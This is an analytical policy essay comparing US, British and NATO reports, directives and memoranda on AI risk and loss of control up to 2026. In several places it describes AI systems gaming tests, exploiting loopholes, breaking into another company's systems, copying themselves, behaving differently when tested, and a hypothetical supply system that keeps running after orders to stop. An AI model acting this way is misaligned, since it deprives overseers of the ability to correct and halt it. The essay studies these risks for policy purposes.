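The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, is based on a review of published research, not on interviews about people's fears or on hypothetical attacks. Its international advisory panel, other scientists, companies and civil society groups commented on the draft. The report makes no policy recommendations.

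In February 2026 they found only early signs of the abilities that loss of control would require. AI agents could by then reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. But leading systems still had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer tasks. This helps to explain the finding, because a system with that weakness would struggle to carry out a long plan while people tried to stop it.

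Bengio and colleagues also report that models recognise tests and increasingly exploit loopholes in them. Their reassurance therefore calls for some caution, because not finding a capability in testing is weaker evidence that a model lacks it than it used to be.

The contributors disagree about a lot. The writing group includes Sayash Kapoor, who regards AI as a normal technology, and the senior advisers include Hinton, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. Their disagreement about the pace of progress matters especially for loss of control. The team considers three paths plausible up to 2030: progress could slow or stop for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically if AI starts to accelerate AI research. Someone who expects progress to slow or stop can treat the abilities AI still lacks as a problem for later decades. If progress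 speeds up dramatically, people might have very little time between the first clear evidence of danger and the danger itself.

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may get stuck with rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, they may leave people unprotected. The report leaves the choice to governments.

### One danger, four different questions

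| Study | Method | Main technical assumption | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone, 2024 | Interviews and workshops | AI could reach AGI by about 2030, and computing power is the best point of control | Assessed: mechanism and rough timing; action proposed |
| RAND on six hazards, 2024 | Literature review, hazard by hazard | AI's dangers come mostly from the systems it joins | Assessed: no compelling evidence for the next 30 years |
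| RAND on extinction, 2025 | Attempt to disprove a hypothesis with three scenarios | AI may be very capable, but physical limits still bind it | Mentioned: taken as given in order to study what follows |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | Review of published research | Progress to 2030 could slow, continue or speed up | Assessed: existing systems not yet capable |

Gladstone only mentions existential risk, naming extinction as the worst case without estimating how likely it is or explaining in detail how it could happen. RAND assesses existential risk in both of its studies, although the second covers only extinction.

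These four studies mostly answer different questions, so they can seem to contradict each other. Gladstone asked what the government should do if the worst case might be true, and said it wanted a wide margin of safety. Willis and colleagues asked what the evidence could support, so a danger without data looked weak compared with a volcanic eruption. Vermeer's team used human extinction as its threshold. Bengio and colleagues asked what research had shown about existing systems.

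Gladstone would therefore treat the copy on the depot server as a warning and a reason to license the supplier. In RAND's first study, it would probably count as disruption of critical systems. It does not fully meet any of the four conditions for extinction. Bengio and colleagues would want to know whether it could survive a determined effort to shut it down.

The studies also differ on who bears the burden of proof. Gladstone expects developers to show that advanced AI is safe, while Willis and colleagues expect those who warn of a takeover to show that it could happen. There was so little evidence in 2024 that neither side could meet this burden, so the choice of who bears it nearly settles the conclusion. A government that commissions such a study should make this choice itself and state it in the contract, because otherwise the authors will make it.

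RAND's later work supports the idea that a report's findings depend more on the question asked than on the institution. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", about a crisis after the arrival of AGI. Benjamin Boudreaux had worked on the six-hazard assessment, and Vermeer also co-wrote *Infinite Potential*. Participants, who had to respond to the crisis, wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan drawn up in advance. The 2024 assessment, by contrast, had listed "response and recovery" for AI as "not applicable", because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain.

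*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, March 2026) listed loss of human control as a potential catastrophic harm, alongside cyberattacks and bioweapons. Romanosky et al. asked 24 American experts which laws and policies would best reduce the risk.

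## Reports of commissions and parliamentary committees

Commissions and parliamentary committees work more openly than departments, which can choose the question for a study they commission and ignore the answer. They hear witnesses on the record, negotiate a text among members who may belong to rival parties, and send their recommendations to a legislature, which can turn them into law. Anyone can therefore compare the witnesses' warnings with the text the members agreed to sign.

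The need for agreement also affects what goes into a report. Members who disagree about regulating American companies can usually still agree about foreign enemies, and in Washington that has mostly meant China.

### A strategy for winning

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in a 2018 defence bill. According to The Washington Times (2021), members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce picked the commissioners, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. The commissioners and their staff held hundreds of discussions with ethicists, engineers, soldiers and diplomats. Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021) reports that the commissioners approved the final report unanimously and submitted it on 1 March 2021, after a plenary that the public could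 watch online.

NSCAI's *The Final Report* calls its recommendations "a strategy for winning the AI era" and supplies draft laws and executive orders to go with them.

NSCAI was modest about predicting the technology, pointing out that five years earlier few people would have expected programs that write prose almost indistinguishable from a person's. That is a sounder starting point than JASON's count of how many people worked on AGI, but the commissioners organised their work around systems that already existed. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) opens with eight chapters on defence and related subjects, including one on autonomous weapons and the risks of AI-enabled warfare and another on "justified confidence" in AI systems. None of the eight titles mentions AGI or loss of control.

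Justified confidence means trusting a system only as far as evidence, such as test results, supports. The commissioners wanted the Pentagon to build up its testing partly to help the United States win, since if AI systems behave unpredictably, commanders won't adopt them, operators won't use them and Congress won't pay for them.

This argument appeals to people who have no interest in AI safety, but it justifies only as much testing as users demand. The officers who run the army's supply system would notice a shortage of diesel and insist on better tests. But they might be happy with a system that delivers on time, even if it places some of its orders through accounts they never look at.

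Competition also shaped the commissioners' view of weapons. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons because they doubted that Russia and China would comply and saw no good way to verify compliance. Their objection is reasonable, but it also means that the expected behaviour of rivals limits how cautious the United States will be. Carlsmith describes the problem arising in this way in his third claim.

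The commissioners recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only human beings can authorise a nuclear strike, and that it seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Such a rule forbids a computer from launching missiles by itself, but it doesn't address the case that worried RAND more, in which a leader orders a strike because of a false warning from software.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

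In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress on relations with China, asked Congress for a crash programme to develop AGI. JASON, by contrast, had told the Pentagon in 2017 to keep its AGI research modest.

The first recommendation in USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The Secretary of Defense would give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders, so suppliers would have to serve the project first.

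Defense Daily reported that a House Armed Services Committee task force had already proposed the Manhattan Project as a model for winning the AI race. NSCAI's commissioners thought such comparisons misleading, and wrote in 2021 that competition over AI was not like the race to the moon. It is much harder to tell when someone has finished building AGI than whether a bomb works.

The USCC's definition of AGI is inconsistent. It describes systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, but adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that fits the second description would be superintelligent, not just as capable as a person, and would be better than any human at hiding its behaviour and getting round a shutdown. The definition therefore implies the first of Carlsmith's claims, that developers will be able to build systems capable of defeating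 attempts to stop them.

The recommendation covers money, contracts and priority for supplies, but it does not address that possibility. It includes no test that a system must pass and no condition under which the race should pause.

The commissioners were cautious about other technologies. In the same list they proposed requiring approval and continuing oversight of Chinese involvement in American biotechnology companies. They also wanted Congress to consider restricting or banning advanced humanoid robots from Chinese-controlled companies, along with batteries and transformers that such companies could service remotely. Each of these measures addresses the risk of control by the Chinese government. The commissioners' concerns would cover Beijing halting the army's convoys through its supply system, but not a supply system that nobody could halt.

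### Was China racing?

Critics objected that the commission had little evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, and the chapter's key findings support this objection, since none of them mentions AGI. The commissioners found that China was developing AI, with "mixed success", for economic growth, autonomous vehicles and craft, data processing, military decisions and "cognitive warfare". They also found that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, and that it and like-minded countries had the advantage in advanced chips.

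They do show that China wanted to lead in AI and was spending heavily on it. One can argue that any country with that ambition will pursue AGI as soon as it looks feasible. But that is a forecast of what China might do, and the commissioners recommended a race without showing that the other side had started one. (The original Manhattan Project had a similar problem. Fear of a German bomb helped to launch it, and the Germans turned out to be far behind.)

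USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a later paper by the commission's research staff, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but describes a different kind of competition, in manufacturing. Chinese manufacturers use openly available models, and this use produces industrial data that improves the AI. The staff warn that even successful controls on computing power for training might not prevent China from gaining an advantage this way. A crash programme to train the most powerful model would not prevent it either.

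In February 2025, Axios (2025) asked Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the project, how the commission had factored in the concern about loss of control and whether he thought it was real. Kuiken answered that he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. He added that there were "definitely risks along the way" and that people would have to confront them.

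His preference is reasonable, but it assumes that whichever government builds AGI will also control it, which was the point in question. He didn't say how the commission had weighed the concern. The vice chair, Randall Schriver, did not think the administration was "completely allergic" to regulation, and said he would worry more about complacency while China surged ahead.

Kuiken had a better answer to the complaint about evidence. He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to tell them if China was further ahead than they had thought. The Chinese company DeepSeek was a good example, since its model had startled Washington shortly before the interview. The model showed that Chinese developers were closer behind than many Americans had believed, but not that the Chinese government had an AGI programme.

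He argues that the United States must act before it has proof, because proof may come too late. People who worry about losing control of AI argue the same way, but the commission applied this reasoning only to the danger from China. If a possible surprise from China justifies a project on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb, the possibility that an AI system will behave unexpectedly would surely justify a requirement to check that people can switch it off.

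There is a decent safety argument for a government project. Competing companies have reason to cut corners, and a single project under government contract could have strict security and compulsory tests. But the contracts would have to require those tests, and the recommendation doesn't include that requirement.

### "Failure of imagination"

The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) came out on 31 August, shortly before the 25th anniversary of the attacks. It was the source of the news coverage, mentioned earlier, that said the committee feared a "failure of imagination" about AI, but its warning is narrower than that coverage suggested.

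The original 9/11 Commission found that the government had failed to imagine the attacks. Benjamin Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University applied this finding to AI in his testimony to the House committee. He said that the government had been unable to take seriously "a threat that did not fit existing categories", and that AI now presented a similar challenge. The technology was advancing faster than institutions were adapting, he said, and private companies held the most important information about it.

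The committee quoted Buchanan at length, which gave it an excellent opening to discuss loss of control, but it then put AI into the existing categories of threat. It wrote that AI tools help adversaries carry out cyber operations, produce propaganda and gather information. Elsewhere in the report, it described hostile states and terrorists using AI to develop biological agents, and foreign governments using it to fake voices and videos. All of these dangers come from people or states with bad intentions.

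The eleventh of the committee's 20 recommendations is titled "Address 'Black Swan' Risks Posed by AI Advancement". A black swan is an event of enormous consequence that almost nobody expected. The committee's example is a terrorist who uses a language model to help build a weapon of mass destruction. This would be catastrophic, but the example fits the term poorly, because the committee itself writes that preventing terrorists from getting such weapons has been a major concern of the security agencies since 2001.

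The committee uses "rogue actor" to mean a person, not a rogue AI system. It also writes that misuse of a model is "difficult to fully control", meaning that AI companies can't reliably stop a model from giving a terrorist useful information. The committee therefore assesses how misuse could happen, but doesn't estimate how likely it is or when it might occur.

The committee was looking for threats that do not fit existing categories. The section on cyberattacks in its report names state actors, criminal groups and hybrids of the two. The OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face the month before, an incident covered in the news, belong to none of these groups.

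The committee's focus on enemies is partly excusable, because it was reviewing the response to a terrorist attack and its witnesses had the same focus. Buchanan himself urged Congress to preserve the American lead in AI and deny China the technology. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials at the public hearing on 21 July mainly wanted the intelligence agencies to do more to protect AI companies from foreign spies.

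The House Intelligence Committee (2026) announced that its review had examined whether the agencies were ready for the threats of the next 25 years. That period includes every date at which the forecasts discussed earlier place a loss of control, so the committee cannot use a short time horizon as an excuse. Its chairman, Rick Crawford, still expected an attack, warning that the next strategic one "may not involve hijacked airplanes", according to IANS (2026).

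### What the committee would do about it

Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee’s Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* (2026) estimates that about a tenth of the committee's report concerns AI, and complains that it offers no specific measure to prevent an AI disaster. The complaint is mostly right, since the eleventh recommendation asks policymakers to "carefully consider" how to keep AI tools away from terrorists, which is too vague to require any particular action.

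The committee wants the intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI systems faster, with "rigorous testing, human oversight" and privacy protections. It also recommends shared platforms with built-in AI so that agencies can exchange intelligence in real time. This responds to the main lesson of 2001, when agencies failed to combine what they separately knew. But an AI agent that misbehaved on a shared platform might be able to reach the data of several agencies instead of one. The committee asks for "appropriate security controls", which might be enough if their designers have considered that the threat could come from the AI itself.

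The committee recalls that the 9/11 Commission wanted to make imagination a bureaucratic routine, in which analysts play the enemy and list warning signs. This advice would have been useful for loss of control, where the signs might include an agent that copies itself to another server or behaves differently when it detects a test. AI companies would be the first to see such signs. The committee recommends that intelligence agencies talk to the private sector more, but none of its 20 recommendations would oblige an AI company to report such signs.

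### The Lords and weapons

In Britain's most relevant inquiry, a special House of Lords committee examined AI in weapon systems. The Lords appointed it in 2023, and it published *Proceed with Caution* that December. The committee wanted the government to ensure human control at every stage of an autonomous weapon's life, from design to use. It also wanted a working definition of such weapons, arguing that it is hard to make rules for them without one.

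This is a stronger demand than NSCAI's, because control at every stage includes choosing a system's goal. The army's supply system went wrong at that stage, so an officer who only approves the convoys each morning would intervene too late. But the peers were thinking mainly about weapons that are unpredictable or hard to explain, and about who is responsible when one kills the wrong people. They were not writing about a system that works to prevent its operators from correcting it.

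In its February 2024 reply, the government declined to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons and kept its existing standard of "context-appropriate human involvement". This flexibility has some merit, since a missile defence system may have seconds to react while a supply system has hours. But it is hard to show that a system fails the standard unless someone specifies what each context requires.

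The peers went further on nuclear weapons than the American commissioners and asked the government to lead efforts towards an international ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Such a ban would cover AI in systems that could give a false warning of attack, as well as AI used to launch weapons. British policy promises human political control of nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". This leaves the decision to use them to humans but does not rule out AI in the systems that inform it.

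In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee published *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*. Its main concern was that the armed forces were adopting AI too slowly.

### From recommendation to law

NSCAI's nuclear recommendation has had the most success. In 2022 the Pentagon promised in its *Nuclear Posture Review* to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" makes this commitment broader than NSCAI's proposal. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress then declared in the defence act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Other bodies also asked for human control, so these steps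 can't be attributed to NSCAI alone.

The rule against letting a machine decide to start a nuclear war was easy to accept because no company sells such a machine, no general wants to be replaced by one, and each side gains if the other makes the same promise. Requiring an AI company to prove it can shut down its best model would be much more expensive, and a rival that ignored the requirement might gain an advantage.

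The defence act that Congress passed in December 2025 did not create the AGI project, but it did require the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare for AGI.

On the yardstick, the passages discussed here compare as follows. None of them assesses existential risk from AI.

| Report | Danger it stresses | Reliability failure | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, 2021 | Losing the AI competition to China | Assessed; testing proposed | Mentioned, through human control of nuclear decisions; action proposed |
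| House of Lords, 2023 | Weapons without adequate human control | Assessed; action proposed | Mentioned, as a need for control throughout a weapon's life; action proposed |
| USCC, 2024 | China reaching AGI first | Absent | Absent |
| House Intelligence Committee, 2026 | Terrorists and hostile states that use AI | Mentioned, as a need for testing and oversight | Absent |

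## Defence strategies, directives and presidential orders

Directives and presidential memoranda show which concerns about AI a government has acted on, because officials must follow them, whereas a commission can only make recommendations.

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. The directive defines an autonomous weapon, in a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. The policy aims to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that lead to "unintended engagements", in which a weapon attacks a target its operators did not intend.

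Under the directive, anyone in the department who wants to develop an autonomous weapon must pass a review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. The reviews take place before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive neither bans such weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", contrary to what many people believe.

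The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also requires developers to show through testing that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, and that people can step in when it behaves in unintended ways. If the weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it should stop or ask the operator what to do. A system that changes through machine learning must be tested again.

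Designers must also allow the people in charge of a weapon to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. A commander could exercise that judgement before launch, by sending a drone against a tank column in an empty desert and letting it choose which tank to hit. The same drone over a town would need closer supervision. The phrase can cover both cases, but Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that it has lacked a clear definition, which makes a breach hard to prove.

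The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, expanding it from 15 pages to 24. According to Breaking Defense, the department added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group to help developers through the process, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

### Which failures does the directive cover?

The 2012 text lists human error, malfunctions, lost communications, coding errors and enemy hacking as possible causes of failure, but does not mention a goal that the system picked up in training. However, the list is explicitly open-ended, and the policy concerns unintended attacks whatever their cause. It would therefore cover a drone that fired on a friendly truck because of a badly chosen training score, although nobody wrote the rules with that case in mind.

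The larger gaps are in which systems count as weapons. The army's supply system selects no targets, so this directive would not require anyone to review it, even if its copy on the depot server kept running after every order to stop. Cyber weapons are also exempt, so a military version of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face would not need review, even though that break-in is the closest case yet to a real loss of control.

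Software that recommends targets to a person is a harder case. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and chooses what to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House committee wants to extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change". This would close one gap, but the directive would still not cover the supply system.

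It is also hard to know how strictly the Pentagon applies the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since knowing what a weapon can do would help an enemy, but the department could still publish how many systems passed, failed or received an exemption.

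### The rewrite that has not appeared

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and required a review every year afterwards. No new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest available, and outsiders cannot tell whether anything has changed.

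The Pentagon may have finished the update without publishing it. It had done something similar in April with its doctrine on choosing targets, which Bloomberg obtained and described in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, published by NDTV. The doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but supplies none. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official was describing the present, so this need not contradict what the doctrine expects in the future.

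Senator Gallego (2026) sent the Pentagon questions about the rewrite. He asked whether adversaries might manipulate American autonomous weapons into killing friendly troops or civilians, and what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces. His questions address misuse and reliability but do not cover a system that resists correction.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft defence act for 2027. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require commanders to have a way to intervene in or terminate a system's actions, and a fail-safe that restores manual control. It would also require the Pentagon to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would write the directive's reviews into law, making them much harder for the department to change or waive than if they remained its own policy.

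### From testing models to removing barriers

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 addressed some of the abilities that worry AI safety researchers. It told the government's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Testers were to check whether a model could assist cyberattacks, help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the development of other dangerous models.

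The last two abilities are directly relevant to loss of control. A model that can act maliciously without a person directing each step has one of the abilities it would need to evade its operators. However, the order was seriously limited because companies could decline to take part.

A companion framework barred agencies from certain uses of AI, such as removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons or tracking people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. It also required agencies to assess risks before adopting AI for other high-impact purposes.

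The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, took a very different approach in its AI strategy of 9 January. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to make the military an "AI-first" force, deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and make a company's ability to support this a primary criterion when buying AI. One project would build agents for work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", meaning everything up to carrying out a strike.

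Hegseth said officials should eliminate "blockers" in areas including "test and evaluation and certification". A monthly Barrier Removal Board could waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy rather than law, so the board could apparently waive its reviews, although the strategy does not name the directive.

Before a model was released, Biden's officials had asked what it could do, whereas Hegseth's officials had to report how fast they were deploying models. A department can deploy models quickly and still test them well, but a project leader whose monthly report includes deployment speed and not test results has a reason to cut testing first.

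### What does "imperfect alignment" mean?

Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An AI safety researcher could easily read this to mean that the Pentagon will deploy AI systems whether or not they pursue the right goals.

The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* interprets it as being roughly about the alignment of AI systems. It reports that the Navy has repeated the trade-off in its own AI strategy.

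The context suggests a more bureaucratic meaning. The surrounding sentences concern learning speed, cycle times and adoption rates, and in the next one Hegseth orders officials to measure how quickly projects deploy AI. Elsewhere in the strategy, he writes that his plan is "aligned with" the president's AI Action Plan and that existing guidance must align with his memorandum. In these passages, alignment means that plans and policies agree. On that reading, "imperfect alignment" would mean starting a project before every office has agreed on it.

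Others at the Pentagon also use "aligned" this way. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials who were building AI projects. Four said their requirements were not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", meaning that the requirements did not match a policy memo.

The bureaucratic reading is therefore more likely, but Hegseth did not define the term, and a department buying frontier models should have noticed the other meaning. The sentence is poor evidence that he considered the misalignment of AI systems and decided to tolerate it. On either reading, the order to remove barriers applies to testing and certification, which give officials a chance to find a misaligned system.

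### "Steerable and controllable"

Trump's memorandum of June 2026 replaced Biden's memorandum and its "associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework of prohibited uses. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticised the new memorandum as paying only "lip service" to constitutional rights. However, the memorandum is more careful than the January strategy about the control of AI systems.

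The White House requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines each word:

| Term | Meaning in the memorandum | Nearest concern in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, under given conditions | Reliability failure |
| Robustness | Keeping up performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | Reliability failure |
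| Steerability | Shaping a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives | Misalignment |
| Controllability | Monitoring a system and taking corrective action as needed | Loss of control |

The definition of steerability is close to what AI safety researchers mean by alignment. The president also told agencies to prioritise research on all four qualities, as far as Congress funds it. Officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and a separate plan for computing resources was to include a test range for national security systems.

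A lot depends on those test methods. Headquarters could monitor and suspend the army's supply system, but the copy on the depot server kept running. This system would pass a test that only confirms an off switch exists. A useful test would check whether the switch still works when the system has a reason to get round it.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is sensible, because a supplier that could switch off the army's logistics during a battle would have power over the army, and so would an enemy who hacked the supplier. But the supplier may be the first to discover a dangerous fault, perhaps because the fault has appeared in another customer's copy. If the supplier can't halt the system itself, it needs a quick way to reach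 an officer who can.

This clause followed a dispute with Anthropic. The company wanted its contract to bar the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use the models in any way it considered lawful, and sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant for threats of foreign sabotage. Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using the company's chatbot, Claude, and Anthropic sued. An appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline displayed with C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

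Trump's June order threatens other companies with similar consequences. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that agencies must end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. (The text requires a repeated pattern of such conduct, and allows temporary waivers.)

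Both sides in the dispute disagreed about who should decide what AI does. That question matters a great deal for misuse, but it assumes that the system will obey whoever wins. Trump's instruction that updated weapons rules ensure AI systems "respect the chain of command" is similarly ambiguous. It could require testers to check that a system obeys its officers, or only stop a company from overruling those officers.

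### A committee on AGI

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to study more advanced systems. Section 1535 of the defence act for 2026 created the AI Futures Steering Committee, made up of senior leaders and experts from the department. According to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by ARI, an advocacy group that worked on the bill, the committee must analyse how and when AGI might develop and how far adversaries have got towards it. In 2017, JASON had told the Pentagon that AGI was at most a small part of AI's relevance to its mission.

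The committee must also produce a strategy for adopting, governing and overseeing AGI. The strategy must include technical guardrails "to maintain appropriate human decision-making and prevent misuse", according to the requirement as quoted by LawAI, a legal research institute. Congress named misuse but only implied loss of control. The committee could satisfy the wording by recommending that an officer approve each important decision, without asking whether an AGI might deceive the officer.

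In August 2025, Representative Neguse (2025) had proposed stronger wording in an amendment to the defence bill. The amendment listed "a loss of human control" over an AI system as a danger, separately from the accidental creation of weapons of mass destruction. That wording makes loss of control much harder for a committee to overlook.

The act gave the Pentagon until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee and until 31 January 2027 to report to Congress. The reporting deadline has not passed, and no findings appear to be public yet. The report will be useful because the committee has to discuss timing, which most of the orders described here do not address.

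### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

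"Internal controls" are a company's procedures for checking its own conduct. They could include a test of whether an AI agent obeys an order to stop, but the reported terms don't require one. An outside auditor would help if it could choose what to test and publish bad results.

Trump had promised to name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. Clayton's office could give the force access to secret information about foreign AI. But loss of control may start inside an American company, where a director of intelligence has much less authority. If the force can't inspect companies or halt a dangerous system, it will have to rely on their cooperation.

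Officials can use the word "superintelligence" without having the safety argument in mind. When Hegseth announced a new command for drones and robots on 30 September, he said that "cheap compute, superintelligence, and advanced commercial manufacturing" had made precise strikes cheap, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. He was describing technology already in use, not the machines that worry AI safety researchers.

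### Britain and NATO

British and NATO policies are closer to the American directive than to the January strategy. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares their wording. The British defence ministry's rules of November 2024 require "appropriate human oversight", and its broader policy refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. NATO's principles, revised in July 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

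Being responsible for a mistake is different from being able to stop it. An officer in charge of a supply system would remain responsible for every order from its depot server, including those he couldn't prevent. NATO deals with this in a separate principle, governability, under which people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Allied governments have therefore accepted the need for an off switch, but the principle doesn't give engineers a way to test whether a system meets it.

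On the yardstick, the documents compare as follows:

| Document | Reliability failure | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Acted on: tests and reviews | Acted on for weapons: people must be able to intervene |
| Biden's memorandum, 2024 | Acted on: agencies must manage risks | Acted on: voluntary tests for relevant abilities |
| Department of War strategy, 2026 | Mentioned, through tests it treats as possible barriers | Absent, if "imperfect alignment" is bureaucratic |
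| Defence act for 2026, Section 1535 | Mentioned, through technical guardrails | Mentioned indirectly; a duty to study AGI |
| Trump's memorandum, 2026 | Acted on: test methods ordered | Acted on: AI must be controllable |
| White House accord, 2026 | Company controls and audits, all voluntary | Not in the reported terms |
| British and NATO policies | Acted on, through rules for responsible use | Acted on in general terms: oversight and deactivation |

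The Super Intelligence Force is an office, so there is nothing to rate until it issues rules or findings. Officials have ordered precautions against a loss of control, but none of the provisions discussed here estimates how likely that is or addresses human extinction.

### Speed and caution

Hegseth's first argument for speed is that a slow approval process will lead to deaths if a rival's drones can find and strike American forces faster than people can respond. The Reuters report in The Straits Times gives an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Hegseth also describes new models as "smarter and more robust every day", so leaving troops with last year's model could itself be unsafe.

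The new Autonomous Warfare Command shows the pace Hegseth wants. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's planners aim for initial operations by 1 October 2027, a year after he announced it. If Congress does not pass the legislation they want, they expect him to delegate powers he already has.

The argument is strongest for cheap drones that perform one task. If a drone loses its target and crashes, the army loses one drone and the engineers can fix the next batch. A failure in a network of agents that plans campaigns may spread to many units before anyone understands it. Ukraine's experience is a good reason to build drones quickly, but it is little guide to how quickly to give such agents access to military networks. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon's generative AI platform already had 1.5 million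 daily users by June 2026, up from 80,000 in December.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability. The GAO's October 2026 findings, covered by NPR in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), give this objection some support. Of the ten officials surveyed, six had identified risks in using their projects in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the projects continuously after deployment.

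Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Staffing is more worrying: the division that helps teams follow the responsible AI guidelines was allowed to hire ten people in 2023, but only three of those posts were filled in February 2026, leaving more than 100 projects for each member of staff. The White House has also proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, while senators want the office to test more AI systems.

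In September 2026 the Pentagon introduced rules for writing software with AI, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers may use AI to work faster, but they must treat its code as unverified, and a person has to approve any AI-made change to functions critical to safety or security. These safeguards work whether a fault comes from a simple error or a misaligned system, provided the reviewer understands the code well enough to notice it.

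## Technical assumptions checked against tests and incidents

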